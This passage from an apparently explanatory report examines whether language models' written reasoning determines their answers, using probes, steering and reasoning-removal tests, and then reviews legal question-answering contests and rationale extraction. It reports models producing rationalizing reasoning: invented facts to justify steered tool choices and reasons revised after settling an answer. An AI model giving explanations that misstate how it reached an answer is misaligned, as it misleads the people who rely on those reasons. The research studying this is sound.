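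But the push continued while the model wrote its answer. In the limes example, the push may simply have made "no" more likely at that point, whether or not the model had already settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final phrase. If the answer still changed, the effect must have passed through the reasoning or through the model's activations while it wrote the reasoning.

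### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

In another experiment, Cox and colleagues changed the text instead of the activations. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and made two versions of each. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the wrong answer without stating it. The model then answered again.

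| Task | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed after wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Appropriate actions | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing a model's reasoning tests whether the model needs it to arrive at an answer, while supplying wrong reasoning tests whether text can overturn an answer that the model could have given anyway. On the anachronism questions, the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters changed 10% of its answers without its reasoning and 78% with wrong reasoning. Used alone, the first test would suggest that this model hardly relies on its reasoning, and the second that it relies on it heavily.

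The probe predicted answers to these questions almost perfectly, but wrong reasoning reversed more than half of those answers in every model. "Committed" is therefore a strong word for what the probe detects. The evidence is consistent with the model leaning toward an answer and usually keeping it because its own reasoning rarely contradicts it.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a model could have answered without reasoning. The larger Gemma model had an AUC of 0.956 on the sports questions but changed 52% of its answers when dots replaced its reasoning, about as many as if it had guessed. The dots may have confused it, since the same model got 77.8% of the sports questions right when the researchers asked for only the answer and also removed the reasoning from the worked examples.

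### The word about to be written

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information that produces it, so a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* with invented puzzles that have several possible answers, so that the reasoning often names wrong candidates before the right one. They recorded activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only replies in which the right one had not yet appeared. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer.

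| Model | Next candidate (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, the probe's accuracy had fallen back to 39%.

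Despite the low figures, the model may have represented an answer earlier. Han and colleagues checked their probe by adding an artificial answer signal to the activations, and at a tenth of full strength the signal raised the probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B to 32%. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model may represent its answer in some other way.

The result was the opposite when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions with extended reasoning. Han and colleagues used a more powerful probe that could draw on all the text so far. When the next option to be mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat the equivalent baseline by 23. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the final-answer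 probe beat its baseline by 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe picked the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct answer.

The model, the task, the probe and the positions all differed between the two settings, and Han and colleagues could not establish which difference reversed the result. Their attempt at steering also failed a basic check, because pushing the activations where the model writes its answer changed none of 400 answers. So they drew no conclusion about cause from the steering.

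Another of their interventions did change what the model wrote. Just before the model named a candidate, they replaced the full activation at one layer with the activation from just before it named a different candidate. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. At least in these puzzles, then, the candidate a model is about to name can be largely separate from the answer it will reach.

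The objection applies less directly to the probe used by Cox and colleagues, which reads activations several sentences before the answer, when the model is about to write the first words of its reasoning. If those words tend to differ between questions the model answers "yes" and questions it answers "no", a probe could succeed by detecting which words are coming. A second probe trained to predict the opening words, like the one Han and colleagues used for candidates, would test this.

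### A decision readable only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a yes-or-no decision that could barely be predicted from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. A probe applied before the reasoning had an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end.

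When the same model was fine-tuned to give its decision immediately, a probe had an AUC of 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the classifier based on words. So probes can find a clear decision in the activations of a model this size before it writes anything, and the low values in the reasoning version are not due to a general failure of the method.

Both high values come from positions where the model is about to output its decision, so they may reflect only the next word. The low values are more informative because they are evidence against the idea that the reasoning merely justified a decision the model had already made. However, they come from a small test of 196 examples with shortened conversations. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning, and the words alone did not explain it.

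Their test of the reasoning's effect is also relevant to the three dots that Cox and colleagues used. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, this model decides to speak at 99% of the moments when it should stay silent, and disrupting the format shifted its decisions towards speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had some effect, but a smaller one than the cut alone would suggest.

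### Decisions to use a tool

Some evidence of early decisions comes from models trained to reason at length. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. This is a choice about what to do rather than a judgement about whether a claim is true.

Before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning, probes predicted their choices with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. The AUC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The choice predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

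The prompt may explain part of this. It lists the available tools, and for some questions the list is empty or contains nothing suitable. A probe could often predict "no tool" from the list alone. As with Cox and colleagues' probes, a comparison with a classifier given only the text would help test this.

Steering gives stronger evidence. With reasoning switched on, the strongest pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with a similar effect on the size of the activations, reversed none. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards using a tool succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. We would expect the opposite if reasoning were an independent check on the initial leaning. But the push continued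 throughout the reasoning, so it was also applied over more text when the model reasoned.

When steering changed a model's choice, the reasoning often made excuses for the new one. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted that the request was for music, not volume, but then treated the volume tool as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the responses had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool, and in 53 of these they found invented facts, settings or intentions. Steering away from tool use was more likely to produce long hesitation.

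### Easy and hard questions

The case for an early answer is strongest when a question is easy for the model being tested. On Cox and colleagues' questions about anachronisms and appropriate actions, reasoning added little accuracy on average, activations from before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly, and few answers changed when the reasoning was removed. It is reasonable to think that on such questions the model usually leans strongly toward one answer before it starts to write, and that its reasoning usually follows that leaning. The reasoning still matters, since misleading text could reverse many of the answers.

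There is much less evidence of an early answer for questions that a model can't answer directly. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B predicted the final answer no better than chance at the end of the prompt, but the model then solved 98.7% of the puzzles. The reasoning probably produced those answers, although Han and colleagues note that the probe's failure doesn't prove the reasoning was necessary. Logical deduction and the decision to speak fall in between, with some information available early and more appearing later.

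A probe may also detect early that a model is likely to answer correctly without detecting the answer itself. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. After four tokens of reasoning, the AUC was 0.84. The probes were probably detecting difficulty in part, because Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. The AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, rising to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. A model's internal activity could therefore show early signs that it will probably fail on a hard problem, while its answer still depends on steps it has yet to write.

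Cox and colleagues suggest that the answers of models trained to reason at length depend more on the written reasoning. They tested one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, and could predict its answers less well than those of the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly more answers than random directions did. The steering method may also have been unsuitable for GPT-OSS, which sends each token through only some of its components (a mixture of experts). Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

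## Yes-or-no questions from the Japanese bar examination

Researchers using a probe may detect that a model was leaning towards an answer before it wrote any reasons. A lawyer would also want to know whether the reasons are legally sound. Questions from the Japanese bar examination make this easier to check, because the articles of law that decide each question are known. Since 2014, researchers have used these questions in a yearly contest between question-answering systems, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE).

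The short-answer part of the examination covers constitutional, civil and criminal law. COLIEE uses only the civil law questions, which its organisers split into single statements that are either right or wrong. In COLIEE's legal textual entailment task, a system receives a statement and the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and must answer yes if the articles make the statement true and no if they do not. In a companion task, the system must also find the articles. JBE-QA, a separate set of 3,464 items on which its makers tested 26 models, covers three fields of law.

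### A seller's release from warranty

In *Task 4*, Kano (2024), one of the organisers, illustrates the task with Article 572, which covers agreements between a seller and a buyer that the seller will give no warranty. Despite such an agreement, the seller remains responsible for facts they knew and did not disclose, and for any right they created for a third party or assigned to one. The examination statement is that such an agreement is possible but does not release a seller who has set up rights for a third party, so the correct answer is "yes".

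A lawyer would start from the rule that the parties may agree to exclude the warranty. Article 572 doesn't state this rule outright, but the article would be pointless if such agreements were void. The lawyer would then consider the exception for rights that the seller created. If a seller grants a neighbour a right of way across a plot of land, then sells the plot with a clause excluding any warranty, the exception applies and the seller is still responsible for the right of way. It makes no difference whether the seller told the buyer, because disclosure matters only for the other exception.

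A program could also answer "yes" just because both texts mention a seller, a third party and a release from warranty. Changing one fact would test for this. If a previous owner had granted the right of way, the seller would not have created it, and the agreement would release the seller unless the seller knew about the right and kept quiet. A program that relied on shared words would probably still answer "yes".

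### From matched clauses to majority votes

According to Kano, COLIEE systems relied on hand-built language analysis until about 2019, then on pretrained neural models, then on ensembles of several systems, and, since 2023, on large language models. Each type of system allows a different kind of explanation.

*Analyzable Legal Yes/No Question Answering System using Linguistic Structures* (Kano, Hoshino and Taniguchi, 2017) describes a system of the first kind. The system builds on a prototype that shared the best score on the entailment task in 2016. It divides each text into clauses, separates conditions from the main proposition, and finds the predicate, subject and object of each. A strict module answers "yes" if all of these match between the statement and an article, and "no" otherwise. If either text contains a negation, it reverses the answer. A looser module requires the predicates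 and either the subjects or the objects to match, and the loosest compares only the main predicates.

Such a system can print the clauses it matched, and this record is faithful because nothing else produced the answer. But the record is not always a legal reason. A lawyer applying Article 572 does roughly match a proposition and its conditions, but doesn't just match a single verb. The strict module could handle only about 30% of the training questions. Kano and colleagues illustrate one difficulty with Article 300, under which exercising a right of retention does not "preclude" the running of the time limit on a claim. The exam statement is that the time limit "runs". The answer is "yes", although the main verbs differ and only one of the texts contains a negation.

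In 2017, the systems had to find the articles themselves. The best version of this system used a trained classifier to weigh the modules' confidence and answered 65.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the winning team. A version that tried the strict module first, then the looser ones, scored 57.7%, but its final step was easier to follow.

Kano and colleagues also warned that six of the 77 questions nearly copy the wording of the Code, and estimated that any method based on words could therefore reach about 60%. That estimate is too high, because a guesser would already get half of those six right. Solving the six and guessing the other 71 gives about 54%.

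Teams later fine-tuned neural models such as BERT, which were more accurate but output only "yes" or "no", without reasons. Attribution methods could at most identify the words that influenced such a model's answer, not the rule or the exception.

An ensemble's output can include its members' votes. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the winning team's entries, which combined models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families with several prompts. The simplest entry took a majority vote of nine model-prompt combinations. The main entry took a majority vote of three smaller ensembles, one of which used further models to reconsider close votes. Models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of past questions, compared with 11.4% for models from the same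 family, so they tended to correct one another's mistakes.

A lopsided vote may justify more confidence in an answer, but it does not explain the answer, since nine models can each say "yes" for a different reason. They can also all be wrong, as in one of the winner's three errors, where all nine combinations behind the simplest entry answered "yes" because they failed to distinguish "all" from "any".

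Prompted language models can write out the rule, the exception and the application, so a lawyer can check each step against the Code. But the contradictory comparison questions showed that written reasons can leave out what influenced the answer.

### What the scores can distinguish

The competition restricts teams to models released before a cutoff date, to keep the test questions, which come from the latest examination, out of the models' training data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*, report that in 2025 teams could use only open models released before July 2024. The cutoff for 2026 was 15 July 2025. The rule cannot exclude older questions on the same articles, or textbooks that explain those articles.

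| | COLIEE 2025 | COLIEE 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination year | 2024 | 2025 |
| Questions | 73 | 82 |
| Best team | 66 correct (90.4%) | 79 correct (96.3%) |
| Second team | 60 correct (82.2%) | 78 correct (95.1%) |

With so few questions, luck matters. If the 82 questions are treated as a random sample of those the examiners might have set, the standard error of the winning score is

√(0.963 × 0.037 / 82) ≈ 0.021

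or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual range of two standard errors either way would extend above 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits scores near the limit, runs from about 90% to 99%.

Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions on which they differ matter. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best teams with 79, 78, 77, 76 and 75 correct answers. The winner's lead over the fifth team would be most convincing if the fifth team missed the same three questions as the winner and four others. Even then, if the two teams were equally good, all four differences would favour the same team one time in eight, as often as four tossed coins all land the same way up. The test therefore can't reliably separate the top five.

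The rise from 90.4% to 96.3% is also hard to interpret, because the examinations differ in difficulty. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three years of questions. Without worked examples, every model scored 3 to 8 points higher on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for the three Qwen3 models. They came out in 2025, and their training data could have included the 2024 questions but not the later ones. An easier examination could account for most of the apparent progress between the two competitions.

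### Sorting questions by what they require

Kiyota, Fujita and Kano (2022), in *深層学習モデルは司法試験をどこまで解いているのか* (roughly, "How far are deep learning models solving the bar examination?"), looked beyond the overall score. They labelled the 80 questions from COLIEE 2021 by what a system would need to handle in order to answer them. A question could have several of 16 labels:

- **Wording:** references such as "the same paragraph", semantic roles, sentence structure, predicates and their arguments, nearly identical wording, paraphrased verbs, other paraphrases, and everyday vocabulary.
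- **Structure of the law:** conditions, negation, itemised lists, references to other articles, and articles that apply to a new subject with the necessary changes.
- **Facts and people:** matching legal terms to facts, working out people's roles, and working out the relations between them.

The table gives results for the larger groups. HUKB-2, an ensemble based on BERT, had the highest score that year. Kiyota and colleagues trained the plain BERT model for comparison.

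| Type of question | Questions | HUKB-2 | Plain BERT | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 65 | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| Relations between people | 44 | 66% | 57% | 55% |
| References to earlier text | 37 | 68% | 65% | 57% |
| People's roles | 34 | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| Negation | 28 | 64% | 57% | 79% |
| Legal terms and facts | 23 | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| Nearly identical wording | 21 | 81% | 76% | 24% |
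| All | 80 | 71% | 63% | 53% |

On negation questions, a program that always answered "no" would have beaten every system in the competition, the best of which scored 68%. On the 21 questions with nearly identical wording, always answering "no" scores 24% (last column), so always answering "yes" would score 76%. HUKB-2's result on those questions, the most impressive in the table, is only one correct answer better than that.

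One question shows the kind of negation the systems had to handle. Under Article 633, a customer must pay for work at the same time as receiving it. The statement to be judged is that a contractor cannot claim payment until after handing over the work, so the answer is "no". In Japanese, both texts contain the negative ending *nai*, but in the article it is part of an expression meaning "must", so counting negations, as the 2017 system did, doesn't help.

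Kiyota and colleagues concluded that the systems were not yet reaching their answers through correct reasoning. They based this on the uneven results within each type and on one question in particular. In that question, A sells an antique to B, who pays for it. Before delivery, the antique burns through B's fault, and A collects 700,000 yen of insurance. The systems had to judge the statement that B may claim this sum, which is correct under Article 422-2. Ten of the 12 systems working in Japanese answered correctly, compared with 3 of the 6 working in English. Yet the English translation labels A as the seller and B as the buyer, which should have made the question easier for a system that reasoned about their roles.

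This comparison is weak because it covers only one question and the two groups used different models. The result for negation is better evidence. It shows that the systems were poor at something the reasoning requires, though it does not show how they chose their answers.

### Whether the verdict still holds

Judging by scores alone, the 2026 winner must have handled most negations, conditions and roles correctly, because it made only three errors in 82 questions. A single model of moderate size can now do nearly as well. In *L-MAD*, Qwen3-32B answered 95.1% of the same questions correctly when the researchers took the majority answer from three attempts.

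The remaining errors are still mistakes in reading the law. The winning system confused "all" with "any", and it twice rejected a correct statement because most of its models read an exception beginning "provided that" as cancelling the main rule.

Alshehri and colleagues also examined 4,825 pieces of written reasoning from five models, and 813 of the pieces ended in a wrong answer. Qwen3-235B did not mention a negation in the article in 56.1% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 cited articles that were not in the prompt in 19.3% of its wrong answers. Alshehri and colleagues report these rates only for wrong answers, and Rana's study of forbidden words showed that a pattern found in most errors may be equally common among successes. The analysis also relied on matching keywords, so it can't establish whether the remaining reasoning was sound.

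Later work therefore overturns the finding that systems fail at particular kinds of question, but Kiyota and colleagues' other criticism still applies. They argued that a yes-or-no score should be supplemented by a measure of the reasoning, since a system can get half the answers right by chance. In slides from 2024, Kano describes the models' supporting reasons as fine in most cases but gives no figures. Checking this properly requires lawyers to grade the reasons.

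### Generating the legal consequence

Some researchers have built systems that produce a reason as part of answering. Choi, Honda and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Natural Language Inference in the Legal Domain via Text Generation*, treat an examination statement as a condition followed by a consequence. They train a language model on only those statements that the law makes true, teaching it to write the consequence when given the law and the condition. A separate classifier then compares the generated consequence with the one in the statement.

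For Article 572, the condition would be that the seller excluded the warranty but had created a right for a third party. A well-trained model should write that the seller is not released from liability. The answer is "yes" if the statement has the same consequence and "no" if it has the opposite one, that the seller is released.

Choi and colleagues report a significant gain in accuracy over earlier methods. The classifier needs the generated sentence to produce its answer, so a lawyer who finds that the sentence misstates the law has found a real fault in the process. But the sentence doesn't show why the model predicted that consequence, or which of several rules in the article it applied. ERASER's models that select sentences and answer from them have the same limitation.

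### Guided reasoning formats

Fujita and Kano (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought過程の誘導による LLMの性能改善と推論過程および性能の説明性向上*, gave the written reasoning itself a fixed form. The model had to state the point at issue, summarise the articles, reason from them and then answer. They divided GPT-4's responses at these boundaries and asked it to answer again with only the earlier parts in front of it. These are the results for 240 questions, with articles of 170 characters or more counted as long:

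| Reasoning supplied | All questions | Long articles | Short articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| Point at issue | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Point and summary | 83.8% | 85.8% | 81.7% |
| Point, summary and reasoning | 84.6% | 87.5% | 81.7% |

Fujita and Kano take the rise after the summary as evidence that summarising helps, especially with long articles. The whole gain from no reasoning to full reasoning is only seven questions out of 240, so the contribution of any one step is uncertain. A step may also have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong, which the averages would not show. In their published example, the reasoning already ends by stating that the contract cannot be cancelled, so the final step only has to copy that conclusion.

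Fujita and Kano used the same format to compare GPT-4 with StableBeluga-13B, a much smaller open model that they had fine-tuned to follow it. The smaller model scored 63.8% on its own. When it wrote the first three parts and GPT-4 gave the answer, the score was 77.1%. When GPT-4 took over from the reasoning part onward, the score rose to about 85%, close to what GPT-4 achieved alone. They conclude that the smaller model could summarise well enough but was much worse at drawing the legal inference.

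Their figures are also clear evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer. GPT-4 scored 81.7% when given no reasoning, but 77.1% when given the smaller model's poor reasoning.

Lawyers often learn to set out an argument as issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. Asking a model for this format makes its answer easier for lawyers to check but has little effect on accuracy. In *L-MAD*, it changed the four models' average scores by between −0.5 and +1.2 points compared with a plain prompt.

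A stricter prompt can coincide with a much lower score. Ngo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a prompt that required it to separate rules from exceptions, match each fact to a requirement and reject any statement with a logical gap. With this prompt, the model scored between 78% and 90% on three earlier examinations but exactly 50.0% in the 2026 competition. It scored 87.8% in that competition with a prompt that gave six "yes" and six "no" examples and required no steps.

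Ngo and colleagues suspect that the strict rules made the model default to rejecting statements. Half the statements that year were true, so rejecting all of them would score 50.0%. A bias toward answering "no", created by the prompt, would explain the result better than a sudden loss of legal ability. A fault in the program that extracts the answers could also explain it. Counting the "yes" and "no" outputs would be a simple first check.

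### Predicting which arguments a judge accepted

In 2025, COLIEE added a pilot task based on real Japanese tort cases, in which a plaintiff seeks compensation for a wrongful act. A system receives the undisputed facts and both sides' arguments, and must predict whether the court found that a tort had occurred and which arguments the judge accepted. The organisers call the second part rationale extraction.

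The 2025 test had 812 cases. The team CAPTAIN predicted the most outcomes correctly, at 76.5%. KIS came second on outcomes with 71.3% and did best on the accepted arguments, with an F1 of 71.2%. In 2026, on 803 different cases, the best official scores were 72.7% for outcomes and 68.2% for accepted arguments. An unofficial entry by Alshehri and colleagues scored slightly higher on outcomes. Defendants won 60.5% of the training cases, so always predicting a win for the defendant would be right about 60% of the time. Two of the six teams on the 2025 leaderboard did worse than that on outcomes, at 55.3% and 54.1%.

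The accepted arguments are the judge's reasons for the decision, which may not be the basis for a program's prediction. A program might correctly predict that the judge believed a witness, but predict the outcome from the length of the complaint. Whether the predicted arguments explain the predicted outcome depends on how the program connects them.

In Alshehri and colleagues' system, the predicted arguments and the predicted outcome influence each other. The system scores each argument and uses the scores to refine its prediction of the outcome, which raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.3%. The predictions can still conflict, for instance when the system predicts a win for the plaintiff but accepts most of the defences. A final set of rules then adjusts the predicted arguments to fit the outcome, changing up to six for each side. These adjustments are post-hoc rationalization, since the program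 revises its reasons after settling the answer.

The 2026 system by Ngo and colleagues instead derives the outcome from the arguments. It estimates how likely each argument is to succeed, looks for pairs that conflict, and rejects an argument if an opposing one is at least as likely to succeed. The remaining arguments determine the outcome. A reader can trace that last step, but the initial estimates come from a neural network that outputs no reasons for them.

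### Debates between copies of a model

*L-MAD* tested whether debate improves answers to the bar examination questions. Three copies of a model, each told to act as a different expert, read one another's arguments. They either continued until enough of them agreed (the consensus rule) or argued for a fixed number of rounds and then voted (the voting rule). The table shows average accuracy over three examinations.

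| Model | Single answer | Majority of three separate answers | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Debate helped two of the models and harmed the weakest. The strongest did better when its three attempts were independent. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, adding participants tended to raise accuracy, while adding rounds tended to lower it.

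Some transcripts contain the kind of reasoning a lawyer would want. Under Article 102, nobody can cancel an agent's act on the ground that the agent lacked full legal capacity, unless the agent was acting as legal representative for another person of limited capacity. Qwen's single answers missed this exception every time, but in the debate the first participant pointed it out and the others agreed.

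Another transcript is harder to judge. Under Article 357, someone who holds land as security for a debt pays the costs of managing it. The statement adds "unless the contract provides otherwise", and the correct answer is "yes". All three participants first answered "yes", then switched to "no" because Article 357 contains no such exception. The exception is in Article 359, which lets the parties agree otherwise but is not included in the example. *L-MAD* presents the switch as a correct answer overturned by a spurious objection, but the objection was sound given the text the participants had.

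According to the researchers, most of the questions that debate never solved required legal knowledge missing from the supplied text. Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so further discussion cannot fill them.

### Missing and invented articles

In the entailment task, systems do not have to find the relevant law themselves. Sakakibara, Li and Yoshioka (2026), in *大規模言語モデルを用いた End-to-Endの法令あてはめとその出力を利用した検索拡張手法の検証*, gave two open models only the examination statements and asked them to quote the articles that supported their answers. On the 2023 and 2024 examinations, gpt-oss-120b scored 62% and 59%, and Llama 4 scored 66% and 53%. Many of the quoted articles were wrong. An answer that rests on an invented article has no legal justification, even if the "yes" or "no" is correct.

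Supplying articles found by a keyword search helped both models. With 15 articles per question, gpt-oss reached 87% on the 2023 examination. When those 15 included every article the question required, it answered 76 of 80 questions correctly. The published totals imply that it answered 19 of the other 29 correctly (66%), close to its score with no articles. One would expect this pattern if the model was using the articles it received.

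Llama 4 behaved differently on the same examination. Given five articles per question, it answered 55 of 68 correctly when all the required articles were present and 33 of 41 when at least one was missing, or about 80% either way. The articles it received may have been enough for some questions, and it may have learned the law needed for others in training. On the 2024 examination, the expected gap appeared, with 87% correct when all the required articles were present and 68% when they were not. Still, a correct answer shown with the correct article doesn't prove that the model used the article, just as a citation can support an answer without having been used to produce it.

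Sakakibara and colleagues also used the misquoted articles as search queries, because the wording often resembled that of the real articles. In one setting this helped raise gpt-oss's accuracy on the 2024 examination from 71% to 84%, but Llama 4's accuracy fell from 79% to 73% with the same number of extra articles.

COLIEE's combined search-and-answer task scores the supporting articles separately from the answers. The most accurate entry in 2026, from Ngo and colleagues, answered 78 of 82 questions correctly. It also found every required article, but only by returning so many that about one in eighteen was needed. A lawyer given its answer to the Article 572 question would still have to work out which article decided it.

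### Two meanings of explanation

Kano ends the slides by asking what language models are doing when they answer correctly. According to the slides, explainable AI must provide both "explanation for humans" and "explanation of the internal process". Kano suspects that the models combine learned pieces of text instead of carrying out logical steps, and calls for a precise analysis of which problems they actually solve.

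The scores for supporting articles and accepted arguments concern the first kind of explanation, since they measure whether a system can cite law and arguments that a person would recognise as reasons. COLIEE has no comparable measure for the second kind. A first step would be to delete the exception for rights created by the seller from Article 572 and ask the question again. If the model still answered "yes" and cited the exception, its explanation would match the Civil Code but not the text it had been given.

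## Lawyers' assessments of the reasons machines give

COLIEE does not grade the argument connecting an answer to the articles cited for it, but researchers have started asking lawyers and law students to assess the reasons machines give. These assessments have mostly been less favourable than the accuracy scores, although the samples are small.

### Published reasons and private deliberations

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It publishes the reasons for its judgments, but its judges deliberate in private. A government that loses a case can't find out what first inclined a judge towards the applicant, but it can read and dispute which rule the Court applied, which facts it relied on and how it connected the two.

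Some scholars think a machine could meet the same standard without revealing how it works. Esposito (2022), in *Transparency versus explanation*, points out that people explain themselves without revealing their neural connections, and argues that in many cases a machine's explanation only has to provide relevant and controlled information. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues similarly that in administrative law, an explanation should justify a public authority's decision and need not explain whoever made it. It adds that human motives are hidden too, so a system's lack of a motive would not matter if it gave reasons as good as a human official's.

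For a single decision, such as the one about the tenant's lease, this is hard to fault. But the duty to give reasons should also affect the decision. A judge who drafts a judgment and finds no valid argument for the intended outcome ought to change the outcome, which can happen only if the reasons have some influence on the decision. A system that has already chosen "no", and can write a respectable argument for either side, will argue for "no" however weak the case is.

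Judges also rationalise, but courts give weight to their own published reasons in later cases, so an argument invented to suit one case can force an unwelcome result in another. A model's reasons don't affect its next answer unless someone puts them in the prompt.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses opaque systems that assist judges, and bases the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions. A litigant who suspects that such a system misled the judge needs to know what influenced its output, which a justification written afterwards doesn't show. The right standard for explanations may also differ between branches of law, a question Porębski takes up in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*.

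Lawyers can assess the reasons by reading them if only the justification matters. If the reasons must also have shaped the answer, researchers need removal tests as well.

### Rationales from human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did both for the yes-or-no task of predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

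The researchers first had to rebuild the data. An earlier collection labelled 5,263 cases as having no violation, but only 1,143 belonged in that group. Most of the others were complaints that the Court had rejected as inadmissible, without deciding whether a violation had occurred. A program trained on those labels could learn to recognise inadmissible complaints instead of lawful conduct. The new collection has 1,573 cases without a violation and the same number with one. The researchers' classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text, reached an F1 score of 0.77, where guessing would give about 0.5.

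They then used two techniques to extract the passages behind each prediction. The first, MaRC, gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and replaces words with low weights, wholly or partly, with a blank. It adjusts the weights to make the following as low as possible:

loss = log P(answer | the rest) − log P(answer | kept words) + penalties for long or scattered selections

If the kept words alone give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the text gives it 0.5, the first two terms sum to −0.59. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the terms sum to +0.29, so the first selection is better by MaRC's measure.

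The second technique, ISR, scores the words of each case with seven methods, including LIME, attention weights, integrated gradients and random numbers. It uses the scores to form passages of at least five tokens, and keeps the set of passages whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

To test faithfulness, Namazov and colleagues rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher is better for both. For example, a classifier's confidence might be 0.90 with the whole case, 0.50 with a blank document and 0.75 with only the rationale. The whole case raises confidence by 0.40 over a blank document and the rationale alone raises it by 0.25, so sufficiency is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. Comprehensiveness is the share of that 0.40 that the classifier loses when the rationale is removed from the case.

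| Passages chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale alone | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Namazov and colleagues are generous in calling the faithfulness scores strong. MaRC has an advantage in the first two columns because its loss rewards almost exactly what they measure. ISR's sufficiency barely exceeds that of random passages. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when it was given only MaRC's passages, so they were a poor substitute for the full text. The methods also select different amounts of text, which can distort the comparison. When the researchers removed the same share of words for every method and retrained the classifier, neither MaRC nor ISR came first.

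### What the lawyers saw

For the legal assessment, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. Five concerned the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the Convention) and five the right to respect for private and family life (Article 8). One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of each case, knowing the outcome, and marked the passages that supported it. Another, Expert B, saw only the passages that MaRC, ISR or Expert A had selected. Expert B then decided whether the passages, taken together, supported a finding of violation, and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

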